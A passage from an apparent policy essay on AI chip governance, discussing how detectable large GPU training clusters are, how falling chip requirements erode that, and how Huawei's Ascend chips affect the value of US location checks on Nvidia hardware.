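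Large clusters are hard to hide in other ways too. They need technicians and a supply of spare parts. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 29,000 could use about 20 megawatts before cooling. Ansari lists electricity records and infrared images among the ways to find such clusters. These methods produce false alarms, since weather simulations and other scientific computing also use a lot of power, and Ansari found no published study of how often that would happen. There is still good reason to doubt that a small group could secretly train a model of that size today.

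Power and upkeep become less of an obstacle as the number of chips needed falls. At the tenfold rate, the 29 chips needed after three years would draw about 20 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building could supply. A group might also divide a larger run among several sites, since startups have already trained modest models across continents over ordinary internet connections. Power and upkeep therefore protect best against newly discovered capabilities, which defenders have also had the least time to prepare for.

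### When a rival makes its own chips

A restriction can also lose its value while it still works, if buyers can switch to hardware it doesn't cover. Nvidia's mining limiter did not affect AMD's cards, and an American location check would not affect chips made by Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

Huawei is still far behind Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Its best chip in 2026, the Ascend 950, is half as fast as an H100 and one seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300, so the computing power Huawei produces in total is about 1/25 of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030, largely because export controls stop China from buying the machines that make the densest chips.

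How this affects an American restriction depends on the restriction's purpose. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to about 750,000 H100s, with each chip running at half the speed of an H100. The 10^26-operation run would need about 58,000 Ascend 950s, or 4 percent of that output, if the chips achieved the same share of their maximum speed. A location check on Nvidia's chips therefore can't stop the Chinese government from obtaining a capability that needs a run of that size. But it could still help the United States keep its lead, because smuggling at the estimated 2024 and 2025 rate of about 225,000 H100s a year would add 30 percent to the computing power that Huawei supplies.

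That contribution may shrink as Huawei grows, and American controls may have encouraged the growth. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press story. By the time the US government agreed to sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing was already urging companies to buy Chinese chips. Huang has an obvious interest in looser controls, and China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls began. Still, losing access to Nvidia's best products gave Chinese companies a strong reason to switch to domestic chips.

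For groups outside China, the important question is whether Huawei will sell to them. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, will go on sale in 2027 and that the company is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. An agreement that China joined could cover these chips too. Without one, a group that wanted a few hundred unmonitored chips might be able to buy them from Huawei instead of breaking the American location check, which could then stay unbroken for years.
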